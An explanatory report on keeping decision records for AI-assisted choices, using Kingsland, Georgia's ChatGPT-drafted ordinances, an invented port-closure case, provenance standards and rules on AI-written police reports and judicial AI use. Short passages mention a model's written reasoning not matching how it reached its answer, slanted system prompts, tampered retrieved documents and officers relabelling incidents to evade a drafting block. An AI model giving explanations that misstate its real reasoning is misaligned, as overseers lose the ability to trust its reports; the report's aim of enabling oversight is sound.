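# Decision records for AI-assisted choices: AI inputs, provenance and human rationale

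## What a decision record is and why AI advice calls for one

A decision record is an organisation's file on a single choice. It covers what information the decision-maker had, where it came from, and why they chose as they did. Courts and ministries kept such files long before computers. When an official, judge or executive decides with help from an AI system, the file has to cover more, because the software selects some of the facts, words some of the advice, and sometimes supplies details that nobody involved consciously chose.

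Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, is an unusually well-documented case of this, largely by luck. In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. He reports in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) that some governments refused, a handful sent screenshots, and many were still searching when he published. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, sent an export of his whole ChatGPT history, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, all from a free account.

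Hsieh traced ordinances back to ChatGPT sessions. On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT data centre rules proposed in DeKalb County, Georgia, and typed "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 the following March, with one member absent. ChatGPT had written or edited most of it, including the preamble, the standards for water and noise, and the limits on generator testing.

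The council seems to have known little about where the text came from. Spell was the official who submitted it, and just before the vote one member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work on that." In *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a second-hand summary of Hsieh's reporting, AI Governance Institute claims that the council was not told of AI authorship before its votes and that Kingsland has no documented policy on AI use. The member's remark fits the claim about disclosure but only weakly supports it, because it shows only that one member didn't know who wrote the text.

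A water ordinance from October 2025 is more worrying because it contained a mistake in a fee. Spell asked in one sentence for an ordinance on backflow (used water running back into the mains). ChatGPT ended its reply by offering a fully formatted version, and he answered "yes" 40 seconds later. He also answered "yes" to a fee resolution and an implementation guide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. The whole exchange took three minutes, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, a column in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. Two weeks later the council approved the package almost word for word. Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, told Hsieh that he had read the ordinance before it went to council. Yet he did not recognise its $50 inspection fee, and he called the $25 annual charge for registering each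 device an error, because it should have been a one-time charge.

Spell responded that "every single ordinance does get human review." That claim can be checked only partly against the transcripts, which show what he typed, what came back and when. Anyone can compare the output with the adopted text and see how little changed, but not whether someone read it carefully. Two weeks passed between the backflow session and the vote, and in that time Spell or a colleague could have gone through every line without leaving a record in ChatGPT. Three minutes is how long the drafting took, so AI Governance Institute is too quick to treat the very short sessions as evidence that oversight failed. Gaddy's account is better evidence, and it is awkward for both critics and defenders, because a human with the right expertise did review the ordinance and the wrong fee still went through.

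The export is also limited to one account and to what that account still held when Spell downloaded it. If he had deleted a session before then, a reader would probably have had no way to tell, though nothing in the reporting suggests that he did.

The procedural failure behind the data centre ordinance became public without any AI record. By May 2026, months before Hsieh's article, the ordinance was in trouble because the council had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. The Current GA's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) mentioned criticism that the process might have broken state public meeting laws. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) covered a city notice in which Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", with no mention of AI. Spell has since argued that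 the law may not have required a hearing, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. The council rescinded the ordinance on 11 May. Only the transcripts could show where the text came from, along with some candid moments afterwards, such as Spell's request that ChatGPT "reword this without sound like we broke the law". Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that he typed this while working on an email to the head of an environmental group who had raised the missing hearing with him earlier that day.

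Without transcripts, disputes over whether AI wrote a document tend to stay unresolved. In Fulton County, also in Georgia, Commissioner Dana Barrett ran her colleagues' resolutions through an AI detection tool and announced that AI had written four of them. Marvin Arrington Jr., who had introduced three of the four, neither confirmed nor denied it, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?*. A detector's result is an estimate based on the finished text. It can't recover the prompt, the sources or the edits, which the two commissioners would have needed to settle the matter.

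### The three parts of the record

A full decision record for an AI-assisted choice consists of a machine log, provenance and a rationale. Kingsland had one of these and about half of another.

The machine log is a computer system's automatic record of what it received, did and returned. Spell's chat history served as one, though nobody had designed it for that. It was stored in a personal account with a private company, and it became public because one official chose to hand it over.

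Provenance is the traceable origin of a piece of advice, meaning the documents, the model and the steps that produced it. Parts of the data centre ordinance can still be traced. Tom's Hardware notes that the closed-loop cooling rule and the noise limits came from the DeKalb draft, which anyone can look up. The backflow fees are much harder to trace. A transcript can show which reply first contained a $25 annual charge, but not what source, if any, the model took the figure from.

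The rationale is the decision-maker's own written statement of why they chose as they did, and this is what Kingsland lacked most. One ordinance required small houses to be at least 152 metres from existing single-family developments. El País reports that Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had set the distance. When Hsieh asked for the reason behind a decision in a resolution that suspended apartment building, Spell replied that Hsieh would have to ask GPT. The model would have produced a reason, probably a fluent one, but a reason composed afterwards is not evidence of why anyone adopted the clause. The El País column sensibly argues that an official can delegate the wording of a law, but that setting a fee or a distance is a political decision that somebody in the government ought to be able to explain.

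### An invented case: closing a port

Kingsland is a messy case, so a simpler example with fixed facts will help. A minister must decide whether to close a port over a possibly contaminated cargo. A language model drafts her briefing from 12 retrieved documents. Before reading it, she puts the chance of contamination at 30%. The briefing's estimate is 70%. She settles on 60% and closes the port.

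A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT is a product built on such models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes them as general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It describes their abilities as "jagged" because the best of them answer expert-level science questions but still make mistakes on some tasks that look easy, such as counting the objects in an image. For the minister, this means that good writing in an AI briefing is weak evidence that the briefing is correct, whereas polished prose from a human adviser at least suggests that somebody spent time on the problem.

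A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. In the port case, an official might type a request for a two-page risk assessment. The model usually receives other text too, such as a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request and that users often cannot see. If the ministry's supplier had written "always lead with the worst plausible outcome" into the system prompt, that line could make the briefing more alarming, and the minister would not know it was there.

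Retrieval is the step in which software selects documents and gives them to the model. Here it selected 12, and the documents it left out had no influence on the briefing, however relevant they were. The advisory pipeline is everything between the source documents and the minister: the retrieval, the model, the instructions, the surrounding software, and any edits by her staff.

Another item is the model version, meaning the exact set of model weights (the numbers fixed by training) and settings in use. A product name doesn't identify it. Spell used "ChatGPT" throughout, but Tom's Hardware notes that his default model became GPT-5 in August 2025, two months before the backflow session. It links his growing readiness to say yes with replies that had become quicker to offer further work. A note in the file reading "drafted with ChatGPT" would not show that change.

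AI advice needs a fuller record than human advice mainly because details that nobody saved at the time may be impossible to recover. A minister who doubts a briefing a year later can telephone the civil servant who wrote it. With AI advice, the supplier may have withdrawn the model version by then, and even if it is still running, the same prompt can produce a different answer.

In the port case, the minister's first estimate was 40 percentage points from the briefing's, and she moved 30 points toward it. Her odds went from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5, so by her own figures she treated the briefing as 3.5 times as likely to appear if the cargo was contaminated than if it was clean. A rationale has to explain why she gave it that much weight, because the three percentages would be the same whether one of the documents was a laboratory result that justified it or she was tired and 70% looked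 authoritative.

The second possibility is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. The minister would make this error if she closed the port because of the 70% figure although an inspection report on her desk contradicted it. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. If the briefing failed to mention a second suspect cargo and the minister let it through without looking, the omission would be partly hers. Gaddy's missed fee resembles an error of commission but may not have been one, since nobody knows how closely he read the page or whether he knew that software had drafted it.

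A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If a single character in one of the 12 documents changes, its hash changes too. An investigator who has a trustworthy hash from the day of the decision can therefore check whether the archived document is the one the model received, but not whether its contents were true.

### Four purposes, and why they pull apart

Advocates of decision records claim that they deter careless reliance on AI and help people detect tampering, justify decisions to courts and the public, and learn from errors. They often claim all four benefits at once.

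A record deters only if the decision-maker expects someone to read it. If the minister knows that someone will later compare her 30%, the briefing's 70% and her final 60%, she may open the 12 documents before she signs. Whether having to justify a decision reduces automation bias is a question for experiments. The City of Kingsland's *Open Records Policy* (2013) makes records that employees create in the course of city business the property of the city, yet Spell went from a few chat sessions a week in 2024 to several on almost every weekday by spring 2025. This is only a hint that expectation matters, because he may never have thought of his chats as records.

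Detecting tampering requires different records. Suppose someone had altered one of the 12 documents to raise the estimate. An investigator would want exact copies or hashes of all 12, along with the system prompt and the model version, stored where the people who run the pipeline could not edit them unnoticed. The minister's rationale would be of little use and might mislead, because she would sincerely explain why the altered document had convinced her.

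A court, or a shipping company that lost money on the closure, mostly wants reasons it can read and contest, and thousands of lines of machine log don't provide them. Public access to the underlying material also matters, and in some places the law already covers it. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* concludes that officials' prompts and the outputs they receive fall under North Carolina's public records law. But access to a log doesn't explain the decision, and a reporter had to turn 1,974 sessions into an account that residents could follow.

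The minister can learn from her errors only by comparing many estimates with their outcomes. One clean cargo does not prove that her 60% estimate of contamination was wrong, because that estimate left a 40% chance that the cargo was clean. But of 100 cargoes she rated at 60%, about 60 should prove to be contaminated. If only 35 are, she is overestimating the risk, and her saved first estimates would show whether the error came from the briefings or her own instincts. This comparison requires records in a uniform format, and someone has to add the outcomes later.

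Buyers of logging tools do not always say which of these purposes they are paying for. In WHQR's *Thomasville implements AI program for city employees* (2026), the deputy city manager, Eddie Bowling, says that a $24,000-a-year program called GovAI will help the city answer records requests, monitor how staff use AI and alert leadership when someone enters personal information. Those aims cover public access and staff discipline. A tool might serve both well and still be useless for detecting an altered source document or finding out whether AI-assisted decisions turn out better than unassisted ones.

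The sharpest conflict is probably between justification and learning. For learning, the most valuable sentence the minister could write might be "I had twenty minutes and leaned on the briefing", but her lawyers would want it left out of any file a court might see. Deterrence makes this conflict worse because it depends on named people and likely readers, both of which make people write guardedly. Tamper detection also conflicts with openness, because publishing a log detailed enough to expose an attack lets the next attacker see which documents the retrieval software favours. An organisation can ease these conflicts by keeping separate files for separate readers, with the machine log held by an outside party, the rationale open to challenge and the frank review kept apart from both. This costs more, and it works only if the minister believes the frank review will stay separate.

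## What the record must capture

The port briefing passes through several programs and people before the minister signs anything. The decision record below has every field filled in. Its times and minor details are made up, like the rest of the case.

| Time | Field | Entry in the port file | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Request | "Two-page risk assessment: should we close the port?", plus the earlier conversation | Did the question steer the answer? |
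| 09:02 | System prompt | Full text, version 14 | Did standing instructions slant the briefing? |
| 09:02 | Model version and settings | Exact version, length and variety settings | Was this answer typical? |
| 09:03 | Search queries | Three queries, date of the document index | Did the software look in the right place? |
| 09:03 | Documents retrieved | 12, with the passages the model received | What evidence did the model have? |
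| 09:03 | Documents passed over | 28, with their rankings | Did the search find something and drop it? |
| 09:04 | Tool calls | One lookup of the ship's last ports, with the reply | Where did outside facts come from? |
| 09:05 | Raw output | Draft estimating 70% | What did the model write? |
| 09:40 | Staff edits | Adviser cuts a paragraph on uncertainty | Who changed the advice? |
| 10:30 | First estimate | 30% | What did she think before reading? |
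| 10:34 | Version read | Second draft, opened on her tablet | What was in front of her? |
| 10:50 | Decision and rationale | 60%, close the port, reasons in her own words | Why did she choose this? |

The record should include the request, because its wording can steer the answer. An official who asks whether to close the port may get a more alarming answer than one who asks how likely contamination is. The record should also include the earlier conversation, since a reply like the Kingsland city manager's "yes" can't be understood without the offer that came before it.

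Without the system prompt, an investigator can't tell slanted instructions from slanted evidence. The settings matter because they control, among other things, how varied the model's answers are. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists the settings among the facts a bank would need when investigating bad advice from its chatbot. If someone reruns the port request and gets 45%, they may only have used a different version or different settings. When the record includes both, they can run the same request a hundred more times and see whether 70% was typical.

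The search entries help separate failures that look identical in the finished briefing. Suppose an inspection from last week contradicted the briefing. If the inspection is among the 28 documents passed over, the software found it but ranked it too low. If it is on neither list, the queries missed it or it wasn't yet in the index, the searchable store of documents. The ministry would fix each problem differently. A list of the 12 titles isn't quite enough, because retrieval software often passes on only a few paragraphs of a long report. Microsoft states that audit logs for its Copilot assistant list the files Copilot accessed to generate a response, which would cover the 12 but probably not the 28.

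A tool call is a request from the model to other software, such as a shipping database. The record needs the reply as well as the request, because the database may return a different result later. It should also list the tools the model could have called, because a briefing is weaker than it reads if the model had access to laboratory results and never looked them up. That list is easy to miss because it is an opt-in field in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a shared vocabulary for software logs.

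The raw output, the edits and the version the minister read are separate texts. If the ministry keeps only the version she read, an investigator who notices that it never mentions uncertainty will blame the model for leaving out what the adviser cut. Over many decisions, comparing the texts also shows how much checking staff do. In a hospital example, Ojewale and colleagues want to know how often clinicians accepted a model's draft notes with minimal edits. The entry for the version read shows only that the minister opened the page, not that she took it in.

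The order of the times matters most for the 30%, because it is a commit-first record (a judgment the decision-maker writes down before seeing the AI's advice). If she had opened the briefing at 10:25, nobody could tell what she thought unaided. Even the right order doesn't prove that her judgment was unaided, because the adviser might have mentioned the 70% to her beforehand.

### Drawing the example in PROV

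A list of fields doesn't show how they connect. The established way to record the connections is PROV, a general model of provenance that W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines. W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, publishes technical standards for the web. PROV has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document, a draft or an idea.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Searching, drafting and deciding are activities.
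- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work. Agents can be people, organisations or running software.

The main relations are that an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, one entity *was derived from* another, an activity *was associated with* an agent, and one agent *acted on behalf of* another. The port case then looks like this, with each arrow running from an entity to the activity that generated it:

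```
closure order  -> deciding    used: briefing as read, first estimate
                              agent: minister
briefing       -> editing     used: raw draft
                              agent: adviser, for the minister
raw draft      -> drafting    used: request, system prompt,
                                    12 documents, tool reply
                              agent: model version, for the ministry
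selection of   -> searching   used: queries, document index
12 documents                  agent: retrieval software, for the ministry
```

The drawing runs backwards in time, which suits an investigator who starts with a closed port and wants to know how it came to be closed. In a similar example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger spots a likely error in a newspaper's chart and traces the chart back to the person who compiled it and the government dataset he used.

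PROV's most useful distinction for AI advice is between *used* and *derived from*. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. The port log can establish that the model received 12 documents, but not that the 70% derives from any particular one. PROV leaves that judgment to whoever writes the record. Ending a briefing with "based on 12 sources" therefore goes beyond what its log supports. An investigator could rerun the request without one document to see whether the estimate changes, which would be decent evidence of influence, but not a record of what happened that morning.

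PROV accepts software as an agent, so a ministry could file a formally correct record that lists the model version as responsible for the draft and names no responsible person. The ministry can prevent this by making the *acted on behalf of* relation compulsory, because under W3C's definition the party that delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

PROV can also record the provenance of provenance records. A named set of provenance statements, which W3C calls a bundle, is itself an entity with an author and a date. A decision record can therefore keep the supplier's account of the drafting and the ministry's account of the editing in separate bundles, each attributed to its source. If the accounts conflict, a reader can see who made each claim.

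### Newer schemes for AI advice

PROV covers any subject, from paintings to datasets, so it has no ready-made types for prompts, model versions or retrieval. Several researchers have recently proposed formats that include them. These formats differ mainly in what they record.

Ojewale and colleagues describe an audit trail that logs who selected the model, how they adapted and tested it, who approved its release, and every later change to its prompts or settings. Each event has a time, an actor, a type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a space for details. In the port case, the trail would show that somebody had changed the system prompt the previous Tuesday, which a file on the briefing alone would not include. The trail also logs human decisions as events, with a named owner and a rationale. But these are mostly decisions about the system, such as approving a model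 or waiving a control, so the scheme as written would record why the ministry had the tool but not why the minister closed the port.

Government guidance can have the same emphasis. The Australian Government's *Transparency and explainability* suggests that agencies keep registries of what they decided, when, who decided it and why, but the registries cover decisions made while building and deploying an AI system. A ministry could adapt either scheme by adding an event type for the minister's own choice. Ojewale and colleagues allow for sector-specific rules about required fields, and one such rule could block the closure order until a rationale was recorded.

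*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a software library that would be more useful to a reviewer with one contested conclusion. It records six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation (of data), inference (the model producing an output), decision, and attestation (here, a human signing off on an earlier event). Every event links to the ones it depends on, so a reviewer can start at "close the port" and trace it back to the documents. In Nakrani's own benchmark, recording took about 22 microseconds per event. The port file might need 30 events, so computing time is not a good reason to leave fields out.

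AuditWeave is weaker on the two distinctions that matter most for retrieval. It links a retrieval only to the documents it selected, so the other 28 would not be recorded unless someone added them by hand. It also counts everything reachable through the links as provenance, so it does not distinguish the decisive document from an input that was never used.

Neither scheme focuses much on what happened after the decision. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes separate records for a decision, the delivery of an instruction, its execution and the observed effect, because evidence of one doesn't prove the next. If a ship docks an hour after the minister signs the order to close the port, separate records could show whether the harbour master never received the order or received it and did nothing. AIREP also doesn't treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened. However, its vocabulary suits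 software better than ministers' decisions. Each decision must be recorded as release, block, defer, redact, escalate to a human or kill, so an order to close the port would be recorded as "block".

AIREP requires every decision record to state what it covers and what it does not. This small requirement is probably its best idea. Readers would be much less likely to mistake a port file for a complete record if it included the line "does not cover conversations or private accounts".

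These designs are all new, and the evidence for them comes mostly from their own authors. An outside developer built a checker for AIREP's current version, and it agreed with the expected result in 17 of 18 test cases, but Abak still calls the protocol experimental. Nobody has shown that investigators reach better conclusions with one of these files than with ordinary emails and drafts. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future research to study how auditors would use such trails.

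One test suggests how incomplete even a purpose-built log can be. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records the runs of AI agents, meaning models that act through tools, using 15 types of entry. It caught every expected model call and every call made through the standard tool interface it monitors. However, completeness was only about 65% when measured against all the evidence that each of ten test scenarios should have produced, because the system doesn't yet capture some categories of event. It also drops entries when overloaded so that it never slows the agent down. Dropping entries is sensible for a busy commercial service but not for a port closure, where a ministry could easily hold the briefing for a minute until the log has saved.

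### What never reaches the log

The worst gaps are where no logging software is running. If the adviser asks a chatbot on her own phone, the ministry's log looks the same as it would if nobody had used AI. Kingsland's sessions would also have gone unseen if the city manager had not exported them. A ministry can require staff to declare their use of outside tools, but those declarations depend on each person's honesty and memory.

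Discarded questions are harder to detect, because what remains on file can be accurate. Suppose the model gives an estimate of 70% or more on one run in five. An adviser who wants the port closed and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.8⁵). If she files that session and drops the others, the minister sees what looks like the model's usual estimate but reflects the adviser's preference. The record should therefore at least count every run and note when it happened, even if it keeps the full text of only one.

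Oral advice may rest on AI output that never appears in the file. An adviser might read a chatbot's answer and repeat it to the minister as her own opinion. PROV can record that one activity *was informed by* another without specifying what passed between them. W3C's example is a celebrity article informed by intercepted voicemails. A note that the conversation with the minister was informed by a chatbot session would give little detail, but an investigator would know whom to ask.

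Some suppliers treat their system prompts as trade secrets. For material that organisations won't share, Ojewale and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the supplier gives the ministry a hash and a signed reference to the supplier's log. In a dispute, an inspector can demand the prompt and check it against the hash. The supplier has to cooperate from the start, so the time to ask is before the ministry signs the contract.

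Product names also hide changes to the underlying model. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists "model weights that change without notice" among the reasons why agent runs are hard to reconstruct. PROV treats a product and each version of it as separate entities. W3C's Primer illustrates this with a webpage that people edit over time, where each version is a "specialization" of the page. "ChatGPT" corresponds to the page, so the file needs to record which version was used.

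Ordinary logs vary in how precisely they identify the model used. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that the name of each log entry include the model the software requested, but this doesn't identify the version if the software requested "latest". Microsoft lists a field for Copilot that gives the name, version and provider of the model used. That field is still only the supplier's statement, and proving it takes further work.

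A model's own account of its reasoning can't be relied on to fill these gaps. The briefing might include the sentence "I gave most weight to the inspection report", and many models write out their reasoning step by step before answering. But the model generates this text in the same way as the rest of its output, and the text need not match the process that produced the 70%. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this problem by Miles Turpin and others, *Language models don't always say what they think*. Seyedkazemi Ardebili likewise separates what an agent reports about its reasoning from what it and its tools demonstrably did, and NovaFabric records only the latter. A decision record can reasonably keep the model's explanation, but it should be filed under raw output rather than provenance.

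### Keeping the content somewhere else

A file that closed all these gaps would be dangerous to own. The port record alone might contain crew members' names, a shipping company's commercial data and an intelligence report, all copied from stores that had their own protections. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires tools that can capture prompts and answers to let users turn this off, partly for privacy. Ojewale and colleagues go further and prefer metadata to raw text. That is reasonable for millions of customer chats, but a port closure is rare and serious enough that somebody should keep the text.

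The usual compromise is to keep hashes and references in the record and the content in a separate store with tighter access. AuditWeave can hold a source's hash instead of the source. Some commercial products make a similar division. Microsoft says the audit log for agents built in Copilot Studio holds a conversation identifier but not the text. For Security Copilot, Microsoft keeps activity data in one tool but puts prompts and responses in another. An auditor can then confirm that the adviser used the system at 09:02 without reading what she asked.

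Abak warns that anyone can uncover short or predictable content behind a hash by guessing the content and checking the guess. If the port record held a plain hash of the minister's first estimate, an official could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and find the match almost instantly. The standard fix is to add a long random string, called a salt, to the text before hashing and to keep the salt with the protected content. AIREP's core fields use unsalted hashes, so a ministry using AIREP would have to put salted ones elsewhere in the record.

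The content also can't be recovered from a hash. If the ministry keeps the record for ten years but deletes the content after two, an investigator in year three can't learn what a deleted document contained. The record and the content therefore need the same retention period. Each item also needs its own hash, because a single hash of the whole file would stop matching as soon as someone blacked out a name.

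Software can do some of the redaction. In a test, NovaFabric's repaired rules removed all 14 types of planted password and access key and left all nine decoys unchanged. But access keys have recognisable formats, unlike a phrase such as "the second mate who spoke to customs", which could do far more harm if left in.

Even a reference to classified material can disclose sensitive information. For example, "Interview with crew member, 3 May" reveals that a crew member talked. PROV lets a record cite a restricted document by identifier alone, and the identifier can be a meaningless number. But if the same number appears in the records of six port closures, a reader can infer that all six relied on the same source. Abak warns about this kind of linking.

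The rationale is the hardest field to protect by hashing, because the people entitled to read the reasons can't recover them from a hash. If the minister based her decision on the intelligence report, she may have to write her reasons twice, in an open version that omits the report and a closed version that names it. The open version should state that the closed one exists.

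## Record rules already applied in policing, courts and finance

Some professions already have rules that require parts of the port file. The most detailed rules concern police reports, where a badly recorded use of AI can affect whether someone stays in jail.

### California's law on AI-written police reports

California's SB 524, which became law in October 2025, applies to state and local police. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a report that an officer produced partly or fully with AI must state that AI helped write it and name every AI program used. The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the AI's first draft and an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video or audio footage went into the draft.

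If this law covered ministries, it would require the port file to contain the raw draft, but would not require the official's request, the system prompt or the model version. By signing, the minister would vouch for the facts in the briefing but would not explain why she closed the port.

The law creates no new right to see the drafts, so access depends on existing rules about evidence and public records. Its supporters seem to have had criminal cases in mind. In a press release from the California State Senate, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association complains that police narratives too often "become the default truth", even when they contain errors. Under the law, an AI draft is not an officer's statement, which presumably stops a defence lawyer from presenting a mistake in the draft as the officer's earlier account.

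The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that at least two states, California and Utah, had laws on AI-written police reports. Utah's law requires a disclaimer and a certificate that the officer checked the report for accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers California's law stronger, partly because it requires police to keep the first draft, which lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote.

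### How one product handles drafts

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, uses a language model to turn audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. EFF investigated the product in July 2025 and found that the draft disappeared once the officer copied it into a report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said publicly that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers. EFF concluded that Draft One could not comply with the California bill.

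Some police departments have had trouble even listing their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not identify which of their reports came from Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". Axon had been tracking which reports came from Draft One, and it exported the data for a Colorado police department that was struggling to find its own. A one-line disclosure therefore helps departments find AI-assisted reports, even if the reader of any single report learns very little from it.

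Axon then scheduled a December 2025 release for an option to keep original drafts, citing new legislation. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the option is off by default. A Californian department that left it off would therefore break the law, unless it saved its drafts some other way. Another setting deletes each draft along with the footage it came from. Axon warns departments that this is too early if they keep reports longer than footage. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative while partly sealing a case deletes the original draft, so someone has to download it first to keep it.

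A bigger gap is that Axon does not store the officer's own input. Before Draft One writes anything, officers can type or dictate extra details, and a department can let them skip the footage and supply only those details. The audit trail notes that they added something, but Axon does not keep what they typed or said. For a report produced without footage, a department could apparently comply with SB 524 by keeping the AI's draft and noting that the officer used no footage, even though the officer's account, the main evidence behind the draft, would be lost.

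Axon's audit trail is better at catching officers who work around the rules. Draft One is off by default for felonies and incidents involving an arrest, and the trail shows if an officer is refused a draft and then relabels the incident to get one.

Departments can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words before submitting, or have Draft One insert absurd errors for them to remove, such as a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Moving words around counts as a change. These checks prove that an officer edited the text, but an officer who removes the inserted errors may still miss a wrong date.

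There is more evidence that departments have adopted policies than that officers follow them. San Diego Police Department (2025) issued an order to comply with the new law, noting that it needs a policy whether or not it uses AI. Such an order doesn't show that anyone has turned on draft retention or compared a draft with a finished report.

### When a court lacks the record

An Arizona court commissioner has started to object to police reports when he can't reconstruct how AI was used in them. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* describes a state trooper who stopped a car travelling at over 100 mph and reported that the driver had bloodshot eyes and smelled of alcohol. The trooper disclosed that an AI tool called Truleo had helped generate the report and that all its facts were based on the trooper's account. The commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, released the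 suspect because the report didn't include that original account, so he couldn't tell whether the trooper or the software had written the observations. The driver still faced charges later.

Fenzel was less strict in a domestic disturbance case in Gilbert, where the officer had used Draft One. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that he found probable cause for the misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. He rejected the felony charge on ordinary grounds, because the report didn't establish that the victim feared imminent injury. Gilbert's police say they know of no other commissioner in the county raising these concerns, so this is one judicial officer's practice rather than an Arizona rule.

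His objection is a good one, though, and California's law would only partly answer it. With the AI's first draft, a court could see what the officer changed afterwards, but not what the officer told the software beforehand, which Fenzel found missing in the drink-driving case. The footage might fill that gap if the camera recorded the relevant events.

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office has suggested disclosure wording in which officers state that they used AI solely as a writing aid, for things like grammar and organisation, and that they provided all the facts. This could make matters worse, because an officer who let Draft One build a narrative from camera audio could hardly sign it truthfully. Even where the statement is true, a judge learns little about a particular report from a standard paragraph pasted into every one.

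Immigration agents gave a federal court in Chicago a starker example. In a footnote to a November 2025 opinion, US District Judge Sara Ellis described body-camera video of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report narrative from a brief sentence and several images. As Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI 'may explain the inaccuracy of these reports'*, recounts, the judge had found discrepancies between official accounts of force and the footage, and suggested that this use of ChatGPT might explain them. She had evidence of at least one such request, which is far too little to establish how many of the faulty reports began that way. Her remark also set no binding rule, and an appeals court later vacated the injunction in the case as moot, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*

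The camera accidentally served as a machine log, much like the Kingsland city manager's chat history. It captured the request to ChatGPT, a record that SB 524 would not have required anyone to keep. That law doesn't apply to federal agents, and it might not cover this use even if the officer were Californian. Its definition of AI specifically mentions systems that draft from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report, and a chatbot given a typed sentence and some photographs fits neither description well.

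Yet this use is riskier than the ones the definition mentions. Courts judge force largely by what the particular officer perceived, and a model has that information only if the officer supplies it. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Lauer that giving ChatGPT so little was "begging it to make up facts".

### Judges who use AI

In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy that bars the state's district judges and their staff from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025) reports that courts must keep detailed audit logs of permitted AI use, recording the tools used and how someone verified the results.

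The verification entry is a useful addition, since California requires only a signature. But such a log would do little to enforce the ban, because "Used a chatbot, output checked by the judge" could describe a judge who asked for a translation or one who asked which side should win. An inspector would need the prompt to tell which request the judge made.

Colombia's rules grew out of a judgment in which a labour judge, ruling on the rights of a person with autism, openly used ChatGPT to "extend the arguments" of the decision he had adopted (Corte Constitucional, 2024). In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's constitutional court considered whether he had properly reasoned the decision or whether it was a product of the model's inventions and biases. The court found no breach of due process, accepting that he had reached and justified his decision before he used ChatGPT. A commit-first record,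 like the minister's 30%, would be the natural way to prove that he decided first.

Colombia's judicial council issued AI guidelines for the country's courts in December 2024 (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243*, 2024). A database at the Universidad de los Andes lists them as mandatory and in force. Before issuing them, Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) reported a survey of more than 3,000 court staff, in which 30% said they used AI at work and 91% favoured internal rules. The true share of users may be higher, because staff were telling their own governing body about a practice it had not yet regulated.

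In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax dispute in which one side wanted documents disclosed, Judge Christopher McNall included a statement in his decision about his own use of AI, although the rules did not require one. He said he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the papers, had checked the summaries, and had not used it for legal research. Anyone can read the statement in the decision, but it is his own account. A losing party who suspected that a summary had left out their best point would need the summary itself to check.

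### Finance and intelligence

Of these bodies, only the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, asks for records of prompts and model versions, and it does not require them. Its 2026 oversight report suggests that firms using generative AI store logs of prompts and outputs, and track which model version they used and when. If a broker's AI tool began giving odd summaries of client accounts in March, the firm could use these records to check whether the model had changed that month.

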